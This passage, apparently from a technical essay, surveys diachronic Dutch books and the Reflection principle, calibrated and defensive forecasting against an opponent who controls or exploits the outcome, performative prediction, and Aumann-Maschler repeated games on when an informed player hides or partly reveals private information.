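The best evidence for this view is that the same kind of bets can exploit people who seem perfectly reasonable. In his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will", Bas van Fraassen used them to defend a principle he called Reflection. If P₀ is an agent's credence now and P₁ is its credence at some later time, Reflection requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

On the supposition that it will later have credence r in A, the agent should have credence r in A now. The agent in the football example breaks this principle. It will post 0.5 on the final only if the Vikings win the semi-final, but its current credence that they win the final, given that they win the semi-final, is 0.6.

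But an agent that expects its later credences to be bad has good reason to break the principle too. Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it should not already be 99% sure they can fly. In an example from William Talbott, a person is practically certain they are eating spaghetti, but expects to have forgotten the meal in a year. They will then remember only that they eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so their credence that they ate it on this particular night will be 0.10.

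An opponent can charge the diner $0.99 for a ticket that pays $1 if tonight's dinner is spaghetti, then buy it back in a year for $0.10. The diner is sure to lose $0.89, yet it is hard to see what they should believe instead. To satisfy Reflection, they would have to lower their credence to 0.10 while looking at the plate. Bacchus and colleagues object that a principle forbidding these credences in effect requires perfect memory, which humans cannot have. The diner would do better to write down what they ate, or to refuse the early bet.

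Van Fraassen (1995) answered his critics and defended a more general version of Reflection, no longer relying on Dutch book arguments. Others restrict the principle to changes in belief that an agent has reason to welcome. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original to be about learning or favourable changes of belief in general, which would exclude both the drug and the forgotten dinner.

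### Incoherence and self-doubt

If the bets against the diner reveal no fault, the bets against the football agent may not either. Briggs tries to keep the argument for conditionalisation while giving up the one for Reflection. An agent has to make plans and draw inferences over time, so its earlier and later credences should fit together better than those of two strangers. Briggs's qualified version of Reflection applies only to an agent that is certain it will conditionalise on true evidence. An agent that violates the original principle may doubt itself, and such doubt can be coherent.

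Briggs separates the two cases by asking whether the bets an agent actually accepts would lose in every possibility compatible with its evidence. Suppose the diner only suspects that they will forget, but in fact remembers, so the opponent never makes its final bet. The diner loses money on the early bets, but those bets might have paid off if the diner had forgotten, and the diner's evidence needn't rule that out. The football agent, by contrast, has learned that the Vikings lost. Briggs assumes that an agent can't be mistaken about its evidence, so this rules out every possibility in which the Vikings won, and the bets the agent has accepted lose in all the others.

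Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that a small change to the story makes the diner fail the test. Suppose that in a year's time someone will offer the diner a bet on the spaghetti, so the diner is sure to notice what their credence has become. If they remember the dinner, they will then know that they have not forgotten it, which also rules out the possibilities in which they forgot. The same bets now lose in every remaining possibility. The diner therefore counts as incoherent on Briggs's test, though they have only gained some knowledge of their own mind.

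In correspondence that Mahtani quotes, Briggs accepted this result because a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalise. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strict. She describes a spectator at a chess game who hears from a master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly and correctly works out which player it is, but isn't completely sure of the reasoning. It would be harsh to call that person incoherent. She concludes that the arguments for conditionalisation and Reflection either both succeed or both fail, and that they probably both fail. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* she proposes a test in which a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for Reflection fails this test too, but she leaves the question open for conditionalisation.

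Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, rejects Mahtani's test because people bet on particular propositions, not on sentences that could mean anything. But he also thinks that the two arguments differ, for a reason that concerns secrecy. To exploit the diner, the opponent must make its final bet exactly when the diner has forgotten, so it has to know the diner's credence at that moment. If it wrongly thinks that the diner still remembers, it will not buy the ticket back, and the diner may collect the full $1. Unless the opponent has infallible access to the agent's credences, violating Reflection does not lead to a sure loss. Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, says that Rescorla uses a weakened concept of sure loss and weaker assumptions about how well agents know their own minds.

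The football agent would have to hide its updating rule to protect itself. Its opponent acts on the result of the semi-final, which anyone can look up, and already knows from the announced rule what price the agent will accept. Hiding only its current credence, as the forgetful diner could, would not protect the agent.

None of these arguments shows that an updating rule becomes rational because an opponent cannot discover it. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalisation succeeds. If Briggs is right, a rule that departs from conditionalisation is incoherent even when it is secret. Such a rule need not be incoherent, even when it is public, if Christensen is right.

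### Changing one's mind

Unlike the agent discussed so far, an agent often doesn't know how it will revise its credences, because the news makes it reconsider evidence it already had. Bacchus and colleagues give an example in which an agent expects two evenly matched runners to tie, and gives each a 0.0017 chance of winning outright. One runner badly needs to win for the sake of a dying daughter, but the agent has dismissed such motivation as a poor predictor of results. It then learns only that somebody won. Conditionalisation gives each runner a 0.5 chance of being the winner, but the agent instead decides that it must have underrated motivation, and favours the runner with the dying daughter.

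Teller thought it absurd to shift towards either runner in a case like this. Bacchus and his co-authors think the shift is perfectly reasonable, and they object that conditionalisation fixes the significance of every piece of evidence once and for all. They add that an agent that starts with incoherent credences can never make them coherent by conditionalising, so at some point it must simply change its mind.

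A defender of conditionalisation could reply that the agent had the wrong prior. If it had thought properly about motivation before the race, its credence in the second runner, given an outright win, would already have been above 0.5, and it could have conditionalised on the result. Bacchus and his co-authors accept that any revision can be redescribed in this way, but this weakens the rule, because if an agent may correct its prior after seeing the evidence, hardly any new credence could show that it had failed to conditionalise.

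Pettigrew avoids the difficulty by applying the rule only to plans. In *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* he holds that an agent that plans a response to each possible piece of evidence should plan to conditionalise, but that later abandoning a prior because it seems biased is not irrational. He credits van Fraassen with the same view of such changes. Van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that a rational agent need not follow an updating rule.

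Gallow describes an agent that spends $0.60 on a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true. New evidence later lowers its credence in the claim to 0.4, and it spends another $0.60 on a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. It has now spent $1.20 on tickets that will return exactly $1. This loss is no sign that the agent did anything wrong, because an opponent who knew no more than the agent could not have arranged it in advance. The evidence might just as well have raised the agent's credence.

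A secret plan to depart from conditionalisation is harder to defend, even if no opponent ever discovers it. The football agent plans to sell tickets on the final for $0.50 if the Vikings win the semi-final, although it now thinks they would be worth $0.60. By its present credences, it expects to lose $0.10 on each ticket it sells then, even if the buyer isn't trying to exploit it. Unless, like the diner, it cannot control what it will later believe, it has a reason to make its plan and its odds consistent now. It could plan to post 0.6 instead. Or, if it has good grounds for 0.5, it could lower its present odds on the final from 0.3 to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which would make its conditional credence 0.5 as well. Bacchus and colleagues point out that any agent capable of simple deduction can protect itself in this second way, and conclude that Teller's argument constrains an agent's present odds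 more than how it later learns.

The directors in the lawsuit can apply the same test to their own revisions. They planned to raise their credence in losing from 70% to 90% if they found a written warning in the engineers' emails. Suppose they find one, reread the file, realise they had underrated how angry such documents make juries, and settle on 95%. If they had not foreseen this, they have simply changed their minds, and the plaintiff could not have known which way to bet. But if they suspected all along that a warning would take them to 95%, they should have started at 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40% = 73%.

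## Forecasting an event the opponent controls

The opponents in the last two sections could bet on the rain or the football but could not control the result. Suppose instead that each evening a security firm forecasts the chance of a burglary at a warehouse that night, and someone in its office passes the forecast to the burglar. The burglar expects few guards when the forecast is low, so he breaks in whenever it is below 50% and stays at home otherwise. As a result, the firm always gives the actual outcome a chance of 50% or less. Better statistics would not help, because the burglar decides after seeing the forecast.

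### A score that never falls below one half

Mathematicians usually tell this story about rain, with an opponent who controls the weather. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, measure the forecaster's failure with a calibration score:

K = Σ (n(c)/T) · |r(c) − c|.

The sum covers every forecast c the forecaster has used. T is the number of days so far, n(c) is the number of days with forecast c, and r(c) is the share of those days on which it rained. K is the average gap between forecast and frequency, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

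Now suppose the opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It rains every day the forecast is 30%, for a gap of 0.7, and never when the forecast is 60%, for a gap of 0.6. A forecaster that says 30% on 60 days and 60% on 40 days scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.66. The forecaster does best by saying 50% every day, which means it never rains and the score is 0.5. Foster and Hart credit this attack to papers that Dawid and Oakes published in 1985.

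Concealing each day's forecast may not help if the forecaster uses a deterministic method, meaning one that always produces the same forecast from the same past record. An opponent who knows the method can then work out the forecast without seeing it.

### Hiding the draw

The forecaster can counter the opponent by choosing its forecast partly at random. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can guarantee a calibration score close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does, if both choose simultaneously. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and weather, but it must decide whether it rains today before it learns today's forecast.

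Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each morning to choose between 49.99% and 50.01%. An opponent who sees the result can make it rain on all the 49.99% days and none of the others, which gives a score just over 0.5. An opponent who cannot see the result cannot match the rain to the forecasts. If it makes half the days rainy, about half the days at each forecast will be rainy, and the score will be close to zero. If it makes more than half the days rainy, the forecaster will see this in the record and raise both forecasts.

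The two forecasts differ by 0.02 percentage points, so the hidden coin toss contains almost no information about the weather. The forecaster can publish its method, the two candidate numbers and the odds of the coin. It only has to hide how the coin landed until the opponent has acted. Holmes could likewise have told Moriarty that he would choose his station by tossing a coin. Foster and Hart mention a procedure from 1999 that needs no more randomness than this, since it only randomises between two very close forecasts.

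A coin toss between two numbers near 50% would not defeat every opponent, but a proof by Sergiu Hart, summarised in Zhang (2026), *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, shows why some randomised method would. If the forecaster knew each day the probability with which the opponent would make it rain, it could announce that probability, and over many days the frequency of rain would match the forecasts. The forecaster does not know this probability, but by the minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games, it makes no difference which side commits first as long as both may randomise. A forecaster that has a good reply to each possible opponent therefore also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. Hart's proof establishes that this strategy exists but gives no practical way to compute it, which other proofs do.

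### Counting nearby forecasts together

If the draw leaks to the opponent, it no longer protects the forecaster. Foster and Hart respond by questioning the score, which treats 30.01% and 29.99% as unrelated forecasts. In their example, a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The forecasts differ from the actual frequencies of rain by about 0.25 and 0.50, which gives a poor score of 0.33 when averaged over the 300 days. Yet every forecast was close to 30%, and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, exactly 30%.

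Their smoothed score pools nearby forecasts. A smoothing function Λ(c′, c) sets how much a day with forecast c′ counts when one is judging forecast c. It equals 1 when the two are the same and may fall off only gradually. One choice is the "tent" function, 1 − |c′ − c|/δ, with zero in place of any negative value. If δ is 0.1, a day at 29.99% counts as 0.998 of a day when one is judging 30.01%, and a day at 35% counts as about half. Let aₛ be 1 if it rained on day s and 0 if it did not. For each day t, the weighted averages of the weather and of the forecasts are

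r*(t) = Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ)·aₛ / Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ) and c*(t) = Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ)·cₛ / Σₛ Λ(cₛ, cₜ),

and the smoothed score is

K* = (1/T) Σₜ |r*(t) − c*(t)|.

With this tent, the forecaster in the example has a smoothed score below 0.0004.

A forecaster can do well on this score even against the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. It forecasts 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. Odd days are then dry and even days rainy, so it rains half the time and every forecast is close to 50%. The forecaster conceals nothing, since anyone can predict what it will forecast tomorrow.

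Unlike that trick, which works against only one opponent, Foster and Hart's main theorem covers every opponent. For any tolerance ε, and any limit on how steeply the weights may fall, the forecaster has a method that keeps the smoothed score at or below ε after enough days, whatever the opponent does. The method can be deterministic, so the guarantee holds even if the forecasts leak. It needs data from only a fixed number of recent days, and it can choose all its forecasts from a finite list.

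The proof uses the forecast as an input to the calculation that produces it. A weight function w picks out one range of forecasts, such as those near 30%, and changes gradually at the edges of that range. Each day the forecaster predicts rain from the forecast c and the weight w(c) using regression, a standard technique for predicting one quantity from others. For any candidate c, the regression returns a prediction H(c). Because H is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that H(c) = c for some c, and the forecaster announces that number.

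Regressions of this kind come with a guarantee. In the long run, their average squared error is at most slightly larger, by some small ε, than that of the best fixed formula anyone could have picked in hindsight. One such formula is c + √ε·w(c), which raises each forecast near 30% a little. If those days had been much rainier than the forecaster announced, the formula would have beaten the forecaster by more than the guarantee allows. Writing out the squares gives

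(1/T) Σₜ w(cₜ)(aₜ − cₜ) ≤ √ε,

and the formula c − √ε·w(c) gives the same limit for days that were drier than announced. Foster and Hart then extend the argument to a finite set of weight functions that approximates all the others. None of these steps depends on whether the opponent chose the weather before or after reading the forecast.

The method also applies to games in which each player forecasts what the others will do. Players who respond to smoothly calibrated forecasts are close to an equilibrium in almost every period. With ordinary calibration, only the long-run averages of their play converge, and they converge to a looser kind of equilibrium.

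### What a smoothly calibrated forecaster can still lose

Suppose guards at the warehouse cost $1,000 a night and prevent any loss, while a burglary without guards costs $2,000. The firm should send guards whenever the chance of a burglary is above 50%. If its forecasts alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, it pays for guards on odd-numbered nights, when the burglar stays at home, and loses $2,000 on even-numbered nights, when he comes. Its forecasts are smoothly calibrated, but it loses an average of $1,500 a night. It could have ignored the forecasts and sent guards every night for $1,000. If the burglaries had happened on the same nights, reversing each of its decisions would have cost an average of only $500 a night.

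Perfect calibration avoids this problem. Foster and Vohra proved that relabelling a perfectly calibrated forecaster's forecasts, for instance by treating every 49.99% as 100%, cannot lower their expected loss, as long as the loss function rewards stating the true probability. Smooth calibration does not guarantee this. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show that, however small the allowed smooth calibration error, some forecasts within it lead to an average loss of 1 that relabelling would have cut to 0. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) attributes this to people acting on forecasts discontinuously. The firm either sends guards or doesn't, so a change of 0.02 percentage points can reverse its decision while hardly affecting the smoothed score.

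Both papers recommend adding random noise to the forecast before acting on it. The firm could add a random amount between −10 and +10 percentage points each night and send guards if the total was above 50%. Guards would then turn up on about half the nights under either forecast, and the firm's average loss would fall from $1,500 to about $1,000. More generally, *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* proves that if forecasts are within ε of perfect calibration, noise can reduce the ordinary calibration error to the order of √ε. No other way of processing those forecasts does better, although methods that aim at ordinary calibration from the start achieve a lower error.

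The noise protects the warehouse only if the burglar doesn't learn whether the guards are coming before he decides whether to break in. If he can watch the gate to see whether they arrive, he will come on the nights when they don't. Smooth calibration lets the firm publish its forecast, but it still has to keep its decision about the guards secret.

### Public forecasts that come true

A forecaster that has to publish might look for a number that will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices, and Herbert Simon showed for elections, that such a number often exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the result using a response function R. If the forecaster publishes p, the probability of the event becomes R(p), so the forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal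 axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. If R is continuous, its graph runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so somewhere it must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting probability.

For example, a candidate's supporters may not bother to vote if forecasters call her victory nearly certain. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this with the formula

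R(p) = ψ·0.5 + (1 − ψ)·q, where ψ = 4(p − 0.5)²

and q is her chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. Extreme forecasts pull the result towards 50%. If q is 90% and the forecaster publishes 90%, her chance falls to about 64%. If it publishes about 78%, her chance becomes about 78%. A forecaster with a credence of 90% before publication would therefore have to publish a different number for its forecast to be correct.

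The opponent who controls the rain has a response function R, which gives the probability of rain after each forecast. R equals 1 for forecasts below 50% and 0 from 50% upwards, so every possible forecast is wrong. If R instead fell in a straight line from 1 at 49% to 0 at 51%, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Foster and Hart point out that a smoothly calibrated method that still works when its forecasts leak will find such a forecast, at least approximately, for any continuous R. The forecaster does not need to know R in advance, because on days with forecasts near c it rains with a frequency near R(c), and smooth calibration forces that frequency to be near c.

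Simple trial and error is less reliable. Suppose the chance of a burglary is 0.6 − 0.5p, because nearby businesses lock up more carefully when the published forecast, p, is high. A forecaster that starts at 80% and always republishes the frequency it last observed will go to 20%, 50%, 35% and 42.5%, and will eventually settle at 40%, which matches the true chance. Against the steep reaction, a forecaster that starts at 50.01% goes to 49.5%, then 75%, and then swings between 0% and 100% forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition for this kind of retraining to converge, which compares how much the data change in response to the published model with the shape of the loss function. For a single probability judged by squared error, the true chance must move by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast, and a hostile reader is likely to react more sharply than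 that.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) drops the requirement that reactions be continuous. His forecaster runs a calibration method against the public for n rounds, keeps all n forecasting rules it used, and picks one at random for each new case. Its error on a chosen set of tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the public's reaction jumps or works against the forecast. This result is consistent with Dawid and Oakes because the tests in his examples change gradually with the forecast. Against the opponent who controls the rain, the random forecasts could fall just above and just below 50%, and these tests would not distinguish the two groups.

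Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated after everyone has reacted to them, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose depositors start a run on a bank with exactly the probability that a regulator announces. Announcing 50% for every bank would be perfectly calibrated, but it would cause runs at half the banks and would not distinguish them from the other half. Announcing 0% would also be perfectly calibrated, and there would be no runs. Researchers in performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies forecasts that change their own targets, call a forecast stable if it performs best on the data it produced. They call it optimal if no alternative would have performed better on the data the alternative would have produced. Calibration after publication leads to a stable forecast, which may be worse than the optimal one.

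A forecaster with an opponent may not want accuracy. If the burglar always stays home when the forecast is 50% or more, the firm can announce 100% every night. Its calibration score will be 1, the worst possible, but nobody will rob the warehouse as long as the burglar believes the forecast.

### Denying a bettor any gain

The opponent may also want to bet on the event. Suppose the forecaster posts odds of 49.99% for rain one day and 50.01% the next. An opponent who controls the rain can buy a ticket on the first day that pays $1 if it rains, and then make it rain. On the second day, the opponent can sell the same kind of ticket and keep it dry, for a profit of about $0.50 each day.

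In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) protect the forecaster by making the bettor reveal its plans first. Each day the bettor announces a schedule S(p), the number of tickets it would buy at each price p, with negative numbers for sales. Each ticket pays $1 if it rains. The forecaster reads the schedule and then announces a probability p, which becomes the price. The bettor gains S(p)·(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

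Suppose the bettor would buy 30 tickets at $0.30, 10 at $0.50, and none at $0.60, and would sell at higher prices. The forecaster announces 60%, so no trade takes place. If the bettor wants to buy at every price, the forecaster announces 100%, and the bettor pays $1 for tickets that cannot return more than $1. If the bettor wants to sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0%, and the bettor gets nothing for tickets on which it may have to pay out. A continuous schedule always falls into one of these three cases, so the bettor can never gain, even if it controls the weather. The forecaster needs no credence about rain to choose its announcement, but the bettor has to reveal its schedule.

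To get useful forecasts out of this, the forecaster imagines the bettors it would be embarrassed to lose to. If it rains too often on days with forecasts near 30%, someone who always buys tickets at prices near $0.30 will get rich. Vovk and his co-authors combine many such imaginary bettors into one schedule, which in its simplest form is

S(p) = Σᵢ K(p, pᵢ)·(yᵢ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ and yᵢ are the forecast and the outcome on an earlier day i, and K is a weight that is largest when p is close to pᵢ. The forecaster can find a p at which its past errors on similar forecasts cancel out by repeatedly halving the search range. In a simulation with 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, the method's forecasts on the random bits almost matched a simple running average. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, with a pause near 50%.

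Against the opponent who makes it rain when the forecast is below 50%, this method's forecasts approach 50% and the errors continue. A bettor with a continuous schedule cannot exploit these errors, because the bets at 49.99% and 50.01% must be almost the same. But a bettor could buy one ticket at any price below $0.50 and sell one at any other price. This schedule jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so no price is safe for the forecaster.

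*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the forecaster can deal with such bettors by randomising. When there are only two outcomes, it never needs more than two possible forecasts on any day. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between 49.99% and 50.01%, and the opponent must choose the weather before the coin lands. The bettor then buys at $0.4999 half the time and sells at $0.5001 the other half, so it gains an average of $0.0001 a day whether or not it rains.

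### How quickly the error shrinks

All these guarantees concern the long run, and a forecaster with a few hundred days will want to know how long that is. Researchers track the total error, which is the calibration score times the number of days T. For ordinary calibration with a hidden draw, the classical guarantee is that the total error is at most a constant times T^(2/3). Zhang explains that if the forecaster uses m evenly spaced forecasts, rounding adds about T/m to the total error, and learning to be calibrated at all m of them adds about √(mT). The two amounts balance when m is about T^(1/3). Leaving constants aside, a forecaster with a million days would use a hundred different forecasts and have an average error of about 0.01.

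Nobody improved on that exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues did so in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), though they did not specify by how much. They assume, as Hart did, that the forecaster knows today's chance of rain, and they let it use today's forecast to correct past miscalibration. Suppose it has rained on more than 30% of the days when the forecaster announced 30%, and today's chance is only 20%. The forecaster can improve its calibration by announcing 30% anyway, despite believing the chance is 20%, because this tends to bring the frequency of rain on its 30% days back down towards 30%.

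Dagan and his co-authors turn this into a game on a row of cells, each standing for a range of probabilities. The opponent points to an empty cell, and the forecaster marks it with a plus for too much rain or a minus for too little. Before marking it, the forecaster may erase any pluses to the right of the cell and any minuses to the left, because it can repair those errors. The fewer marks the forecaster can leave, the smaller its calibration error.

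*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) places the marks better and gives the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288. For a million days, this lowers the total error only from 10,000 to about 9,500, again leaving constants aside. The proof uses the minimax theorem and so gives no efficient method. Zhang's efficient method beats T^(2/3) by an unspecified amount, but its running time grows as T^(7/2)·log T, or more than 10²¹ steps for a million days. There is still plenty of room for improvement, since the best opponent that Dagan and colleagues could construct forces a total error of order T^0.54389, or about 1,800 for a million days.

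Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024 that a forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error over T days to the order of √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that no forecaster can guarantee a lower order. The paper also cites a deterministic method from 2025 whose guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, and hence even if the forecasts leak. The total adjustment needed to make the method's forecasts perfectly calibrated is at most 2√T + 1. For a million days, that is 2,001, or an average of 0.2 percentage points a day.

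Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can keep its smoothed error far below √T when the opponent decides the weather by tossing a fair coin. The number of rainy days drifts from its expected value by about √T, but this drift doesn't force the error to be that large. If it has rained more than forecast so far, the forecaster says slightly more than 50% for a while, which removes the surplus and only slightly worsens its calibration.

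Ji and Gu's opponent makes this correction expensive. It keeps a running total of the surplus, S, and makes it rain with probability

1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3.

When it has rained more than forecast, the opponent makes rain more likely. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster must announce a number even higher than this raised probability. After a shortage, it must announce a number below the true probability. Its high forecasts are then too high and its low ones too low, which a smooth test can detect. If the forecaster instead lets the surplus grow to r (333 days in a million-day contest), the opponent makes it rain every day from then on. The surplus can then never shrink, because no forecast can exceed 100%.

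Ji and Gu prove that opponents who know the forecaster's method can force an error of the same order whether or not they see the forecasts. They can play out the whole contest in advance against the method's average forecasts, then fix the entire sequence of rainy and dry days. Hiding the daily forecasts can therefore reduce the forecaster's smoothed error by at most a constant factor.

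## Using private information without giving it away

An agent that never states a forecast still reveals something about its credence by acting on it. The directors in the lawsuit, for example, would do this by making a generous settlement offer after reading their engineers' emails. They could avoid it by offering what they would have offered without reading the emails, but then they would gain nothing from reading them. An agent that faces the same opponent repeatedly has to choose how much of its information to use now and how much to keep secret for later.

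Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler solved this problem for zero-sum games in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) surveys their theory, which covers games that two players repeat many times when only one of them knows the payoffs.

### A burglar who knows where the copper is

Suppose a firm has two warehouses, North and South. One holds copper for the whole year and the other holds empty crates. The burglar knows which one has the copper, while the guard thinks each is equally likely to have it. Each night the burglar picks a warehouse to visit while the guard picks one to watch. The burglar steals one load of copper if he visits the copper warehouse and the guard is at the other. Otherwise he gets nothing.

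| Burglar visits | Copper in North, guard at South | Copper in North, guard at North | Copper in South, guard at South | Copper in South, guard at North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Muddy footprints show the guard each morning where the burglar went, but nobody counts the copper until the end of the year. The model needs this delay because players who saw their payoffs every round would quickly work out the true state (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008, *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*).

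If the game lasted one night, the burglar would go to the warehouse with the copper. The guard could only guess, so the burglar would get half a load on average. In a year-long game, the guard would learn from the footprints where the copper is, and the burglar would get nothing for the rest of the year. He does much better by ignoring what he knows and tossing a coin every night. He then picks the right warehouse half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times, which gives him an average of 1/4 of a load per night, or about 91 loads in a year.

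Aumann and Maschler call this way of playing non-revealing. In the non-revealing game, the informed player acts as if it did not know the state, so both players face the average of the possible payoff matrices. If A and B are the matrices for the two states and p is the opponent's credence in the first state, the value of this game is

u(p) = maxₓ min_y x·[pA + (1 − p)B]·y,

where x and y are the probabilities with which the informed player chooses its rows and the opponent its columns. This is the most the informed player can guarantee per round without giving anything away. The burglar's average matrix has p and 1 − p on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is 1/2.

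They proved that the long-run value of the real game is cav u(p), the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, so cav u is like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of u. The burglar's p(1 − p) is already concave, so in a long game he cannot improve on 1/4 a night by using what he knows.

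### When full disclosure costs nothing

Other informed players can act on everything they know. Suppose a van has to make a delivery every day by the north road or the south road, and police patrol one of them. The driver knows which one, but the robbers don't. Each day the robbers wait on one road, and they succeed only if the van takes that road and police don't patrol it.

| Van takes | Police on north road, robbers north | Police on north road, robbers south | Police on south road, robbers north | Police on south road, robbers south |
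|---|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| South road | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The driver should take the patrolled road every day. The robbers will soon learn where the police are, but they can't use this information. If the driver tried to keep it secret by choosing roads at random, the robbers would succeed one day in four. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is negative except at p = 0 and p = 1. A string stretched over its graph is a flat line at zero. The driver reaches that line by always taking the patrolled road, which moves the robbers' credence to 0 or 1.

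### Giving away part of the secret

Revealing some private information can work better than revealing all or none of it. Suppose an oil company knows which of two valleys, East or West, contains oil, while a rival thinks each is equally likely. Every month the company drills in one valley, and at the same time the rival either buys leases in one valley or stays out. The table shows the company's profit in millions of dollars. The rival's profit is the negative of the company's, and neither learns its profits until the end.

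| Company drills | Oil in East, rival buys West | Oil in East, rival buys East | Oil in East, rival stays out | Oil in West, rival buys West | Oil in West, rival buys East | Oil in West, rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| West | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the company always drills where the oil is, the rival will buy leases in the same valley and the company will make nothing. If the company ignores what it knows, the rival can stay out, but the company then drills in the right valley only half the time and again makes nothing on average.

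The company can do better by holding a lottery before the first month. It draws "high" with probability 3/4 if the oil is in East and 1/4 if the oil is in West, and otherwise it draws "low". After "high" it drills in East every month, and after "low" it drills in West every month.

A rival that sees drilling in East, and knows how the lottery works, should now put the chance of oil in East at

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

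If the opponent buys in East, it will be wrong one time in four and lose an average of $1 million a month. Buying in West would cost it $3 million. If it stays out, it loses $2 million three times in four and gains $2 million otherwise, which is also an average loss of $1 million. The company therefore makes at least $1 million a month, and by symmetry it makes the same after "low". To do this, it has to drill in the wrong valley one time in four for as long as the game lasts.

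In this game u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. It is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, and peaks at a height of 1 at 1/4 and 3/4. The string is flat between the peaks, and the lottery moves the company from the dip at 1/2 to one of them.

The forecaster that randomised against the opponent who controlled the rain had to hide the result of its coin toss, but the oil company's rival can see the result of the lottery and know the odds without learning where the oil is.

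The same method works for other priors, as long as the posteriors average out to the prior. To produce signal s with overall probability λₛ, and leave the opponent with posterior pₛ(k) in each state k, the informed player should send s in state k with probability

λₛ·pₛ(k) / p(k).

Suppose the rival starts with a credence of 0.4 that the oil is in East, and the company wants to move it to 3/4 or 1/4. Those two credences average to 0.4 if "high" has an overall probability of 0.3. The company should draw "high" with probability 0.3 × 0.75/0.4, or about 0.56, if the oil is in East, and 0.3 × 0.25/0.6, or 0.125, if it is in West. With more than a few states, the best lottery is hard to find by inspection, and Gilpin and Sandholm give an algorithm that gets as close to the best payoff as one likes.

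Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend the result that one lottery at the start is enough to any objective that depends only on long-run play, such as an investor's average profit combined with a dislike of fluctuations. They also mention that Aumann and Maschler's work influenced the study of persuasion, in which a sender may commit beforehand to a rule for what it will disclose.

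### Why gradual disclosure does no better

The oil company cannot earn more in the long run by releasing its information slowly, because the rival's credence can only move so much in total. Before each month, the rival's expected credence after that month equals its current one. The squared changes in a credence that starts at p therefore have a total expected value of at most p(1 − p), or 0.25 if p is 1/2. Any month in which the company drills very differently depending on where the oil is adds to this total, so in nearly all months it must act almost as if it were uninformed. In those months, a rival that plays well can hold the company's earnings to about u at the current credence. The average of u over the credences the rival might end up with is never more than cav u(p).

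In this argument the rival knows the company's strategy, which it needs to update its credence. Renault describes another method, introduced by Kohlberg in 1975, that works without this knowledge. The guard could keep two ledgers, one for what the burglar would have taken so far if the copper is in North and one for what he would have taken if it is in South. When the North ledger averages more than 1/4 a night, the guard watches North more often, and likewise for South. In the long run the guard can keep both averages from rising noticeably above 1/4, whatever the burglar does.

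### Short games and opponents who don't watch

The argument against using information is weaker in a short game. If the burglar has two nights, he should ignore what he knows on the first and go straight to the copper on the second, for an average of 3/8 a night. Renault shows that the informed player's average payoff never rises as the game gets longer, and that over T rounds it exceeds cav u(p) by at most

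M·Σₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) / √T,

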